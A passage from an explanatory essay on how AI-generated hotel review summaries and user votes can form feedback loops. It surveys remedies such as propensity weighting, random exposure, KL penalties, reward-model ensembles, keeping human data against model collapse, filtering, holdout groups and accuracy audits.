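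They also tested the method on real ratings. A recommender trained on Yahoo users' ratings of songs they had chosen themselves predicted their ratings of songs picked at random. Weighting reduced its squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a similar test with 290 people shopping for coats, the error fell from 1.20 to 1.09. Random selection makes these fair tests of accuracy, but both used fixed collections of ratings, so they can't show what happens when a weighted model chooses what people see next.

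In both tests the researchers had to estimate the chances, since users had chosen many of the items themselves. These estimates can miss important influences, such as a friend's advice to try a song. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) shows that such hidden influences leave the result biased even if developers tune the method with a few randomly collected ratings. Weighting also doesn't correct the ratings themselves. If the summary led a guest to give four stars instead of three, weighting only changes how much that rating counts.

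With random exposure, the site shows a small share of readers a randomly chosen summary, so every candidate has a known chance of appearing. For example, if the site has five candidates for a hotel and sets aside 5 per cent of 100,000 page views, each candidate gets 1,000 views. If one reader in ten votes, each gets about 100 votes, and the margin of error is about ten percentage points. That is too wide to separate two summaries that differ by five points, although the site could combine votes from many hotels to compare styles. Some readers will see a worse summary because of the test, so the site should remove false ones first.

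Some evidence from a live feedback loop supports this remedy. On the Chinese short-video platform, a small random boost for celebrity videos seems to have let the recommender detect an interest it had been missing.

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, adapted weighting to systems that retrain repeatedly. Such a system recommends items in each round based on its latest estimate of every user's taste. The method divides each rating by the probability of the recommendation given that estimate. The operator knows this probability because its own software set it. Many systems never recommend an item to the same person twice, so the probability drops to zero after the first time. The method fills these gaps with reactions from other rounds, assuming that a person would have reacted the same way in the missing rounds. That assumption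 fails if the system is gradually changing people's tastes, unless the developers also model the change.

Krauth and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback by comparing each recommender with a "shadow" version that learned from randomly chosen items. In a simulation based on MovieLens ratings, feedback made users' recommendations more alike, and the correction reduced the similarity. Their second simulation copied the one in which Chaney and colleagues had found that feedback homogenises users. There, both the shadow version and the correction made recommendations more alike than the ordinary recommender did. The homogenisation in that case must therefore have had another cause, and Krauth and colleagues suggest the algorithm's built-in assumptions or the amount of data.

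The correction made predictions more accurate in two simulations, and in a third it reduced the squared error by 9 per cent compared with no correction. All the users were simulated.

If a hotel site's summaries of different hotels were growing more alike, it could use the shadow comparison by training a second copy of the model using only votes on randomly displayed summaries. If that copy's summaries were just as similar to one another, the site should look for the cause in the model or its instructions, because correcting the votes would not help.

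### During training

Developers can also limit how much training changes a model to raise its score. The most direct way is a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from the original model's. The penalty can't correct the problem if the original model's writing was already too cheerful, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked no better than stopping training early.

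To decide when to stop training, developers save copies of the model along the way and ask people to compare each copy's summaries with the original model's. They keep the last copy before approval starts to fall. The comparisons are the main expense, since a team needs roughly 1,500 for each copy to reliably detect a fall in approval from 65 to 60 per cent. If the raters can't recognise errors, their approval may never fall, and the team will train for too long.

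Ensembles can limit the effect of an individual reward model's mistakes. Developers train several reward models, for example on different samples of the ratings, and use their average or lowest score. Suppose five reward models all give a plain summary a score of 1. For a strange summary full of superlatives, four give 0.2 and the fifth, by mistake, gives 3. Training on the fifth alone would favour the strange summary, but its average score is only 0.76, so the plain summary scores higher overall. Developers must train and run five models instead of one. An ensemble does not help when all five models make the same mistake, as they will if most raters like cheerful summaries. Using the lowest score may also penalise a good summary just because it is unusual.

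A reward for variety works against the tendency of training to turn a modest preference into a near-universal style. One version, related to the proposal by Xiao and colleagues, maximises

average score + τ × entropy.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible texts, and τ sets how strongly training rewards that spread. The optimal probability of each text is proportional to exp(score/τ). If 60 per cent of raters prefer the agreeable style and τ is 1, the model writes 60 per cent of its summaries in that style. The starting model doesn't appear in this formula, so training again next month on the same preferences leaves the share at 60 per cent, whereas a KL penalty with a moving reference would let it rise.

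But entropy counts every possible text, including nonsense, so either the reward model must reliably give nonsense very low scores or developers must add a KL penalty, which brings back the influence of the starting model. Varying the style also doesn't make summaries more accurate, since ten differently worded summaries can all leave out the food poisoning.

### In the pool

A site first needs to know where each text in its pool came from. *Context Collapse* (2026) includes provenance filtering, or identifying machine-written text so that developers can exclude it, among the defences against model collapse. Doing this afterwards with a detector is imprecise. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 reviews are machine-written, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the human ones. Removing everything it flags leaves 200 machine-written reviews and discards 400 human ones,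 perhaps from people whose writing resembles a model's.

Recording the source when a text arrives is more reliable. X already does this for notes from AI writers. A hotel site should also record whether the reviewer had seen a summary, and which version, because people who write their own reviews can still repeat what they read. The site could then write each new summary from the reviews of guests who had not seen the last one. But if only a tenth of reviewers had not seen it, a hotel with 20 reviews would have about two left to summarise.

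A second defence is to keep the original human text and add generated text to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* tested this by training a series of small language models on children's stories, with each model writing new stories for the next. The error on unseen text rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the stories. Having more text explains only part of the difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when they replaced the old stories with a larger set of generated ones each round.

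For a simple statistical model, the paper also works out the error exactly. If the first model's error is 1, then after n rounds it is

n if each round's data replace the last,

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² if all the data stay.

After ten rounds, the two sums are 10 and 1.55. The second never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. Each round adds new random errors, but the data from round n are only 1/n of the total, so their effect on the squared error shrinks to 1/n².

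In a test with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly even though the old data was kept. The generated faces lost details such as glasses but kept major differences such as gender. Rare complaints about a hotel may be lost in the same way.

Later papers differ on how much protection this gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that keeping old data only delays collapse, so each round may need fresh human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that models stay stable only with a high enough share of real data. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), the final model can be worse than one trained on the real data alone. This agrees with the formula, since 1.64 is more than 1.

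Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) show in *Strong Model Collapse* that, in their mathematical setting, a training set with as little as 1 per cent generated data can reach a point where adding more data brings no improvement. Part of the dispute is over the definition of "collapse". *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the word for an error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for an error that stops shrinking, so both results can hold at once.

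The kind of generated text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that rephrased versions of existing text could help when mixed with natural text, while textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse. Summaries are closer to rephrasings, which is mildly encouraging, but the paper examined only a single round of training, which is weak evidence about a loop.

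These experiments on keeping human data also don't include raters, whose preferences can still spread even when all the old text is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lists human filtering as a question for later research.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied filtering in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. A checker, either a person or another model, accepts or rejects each generated item, and the next model learns only from the accepted ones. The paper proves for a simple statistical model that repeated filtering draws the model toward the checker's beliefs.

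Suppose that 5 per cent of a hotel's guests fall ill, the model's summaries imply 9 per cent, and the checker believes the figure is 3 per cent. If each round of checking halves the gap between the summaries and the checker's belief, the implied figure falls to 6 per cent, then 4.5, then 3.75, and continues towards 3. The error shrinks from 4 points to half a point in two rounds, then grows towards 2 points. A stricter checker would move the summaries towards 3 per cent faster, but they would still settle there.

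Yi and colleagues also ran 15 rounds with a small language model that summarised news articles. In each round they kept the one-eighth of its summaries that were closest in wording to human-written ones. The model's score improved over the early rounds and then levelled off, while a model trained without the filter made no real progress. This filter relied on a human-written summary of every article, and no hotel site has summaries like that. If readers' votes decided which summaries to keep, the theory suggests that the summaries would end up reflecting what readers already believe.

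### Watching for drift

Most of these remedies have no published test in a live loop, where real people's reactions change a system that then serves them again.

| Remedy | Most relevant test | Tested in a live loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the summary after the reviews | Experiment with 278 people | No |
| "AI-generated" label | Experiment on a car-sales site | Real customers, but no retraining reported |
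| Hindsight ratings | Training with simulated users, then 200 people | No |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | Existing ratings of songs and coats | No |
| Random exposure | Boost for celebrity videos | Yes |
| Correction for repeated retraining | Simulated users | No |
| Bridging | Community Notes | In daily use |
| KL penalties, early stopping, ensembles and variety rewards | Training experiments | No |
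| Labelling machine-written text | Community Notes | In daily use, effect on the pool unknown |
| Keeping human text | Repeated training of small models | No |
| Filtering generated text | 15 rounds of news summaries | No |

A site that adopts any of these remedies will have to measure the results itself. It could, for example, keep a holdout group, a random set of users who never see summaries when they book or write a review. If these users post more complaints per stay than everyone else but ask for refunds equally often, the summaries are probably suppressing complaints. If they also ask for more refunds, the summaries are probably helping everyone else choose better hotels.

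If individual ratings typically vary by about one star, the holdout group would need to post about 2,500 reviews to detect a difference as small as the 0.056 stars in the Tripadvisor study. With 1 per cent of users in the group, the site would have to collect about 250,000 reviews, which only a large site could do. The users in the group lose whatever benefit the summaries bring. They also read reviews by people who have seen summaries, so if the whole pool drifts, they will drift with it and the comparison will understate the effect. The site would learn more about the pool by hiding the summaries of randomly chosen hotels from everyone.

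Accuracy audits check summaries independently, which ratings can't do. Each month, trained readers compare a sample of summaries with the full sets of reviews, without knowing how users voted, and record unsupported claims and missing warnings. A purely random sample is an inefficient way to find rare faults. If 2 per cent of summaries omit a serious danger, a sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none.

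It is better to check a larger share of the risky hotels and then weight the results. Suppose that 500 of a site's 10,000 hotels have several reports of illness. Auditors read 100 summaries from these hotels and 100 from the other 9,500, and find 30 failures in the first group and one in the second. Each failure in the first group stands for five hotels and the one in the second for 95, so the estimated total is 245 hotels, or about 2.5 per cent. Without weighting, the estimate would be 15.5 per cent.

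Auditors' standards can change as well, so each batch should include a few summaries from earlier months. If the auditors now pass old summaries that they once failed, an apparent improvement in the model may be due to more lenient auditing. Checking summaries against the reviews would also miss complaints that guests never posted. Hygiene inspections and refund requests could reveal some of those.

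A site could get an early warning of lost variety by listing the topics in each summary and calculating the overlap between pairs, as the recommender studies did with films. This overlap means little alone because similar hotels deserve similar summaries, so the site should track it alongside the same figure for the reviews.

If the overlap between summaries rises from 40 to 60 per cent in a year while the overlap between reviews stays at 35, the summaries are growing more alike independently of the reviews. If both rise, the hotels may have become more alike, or the summaries may be influencing the reviewers. Reviews of hotels whose summaries are hidden would help show which. A topic count would still miss a change from "food poisoning" to "concerns about the food", so the site should count warnings about illness, assault and other serious dangers separately.
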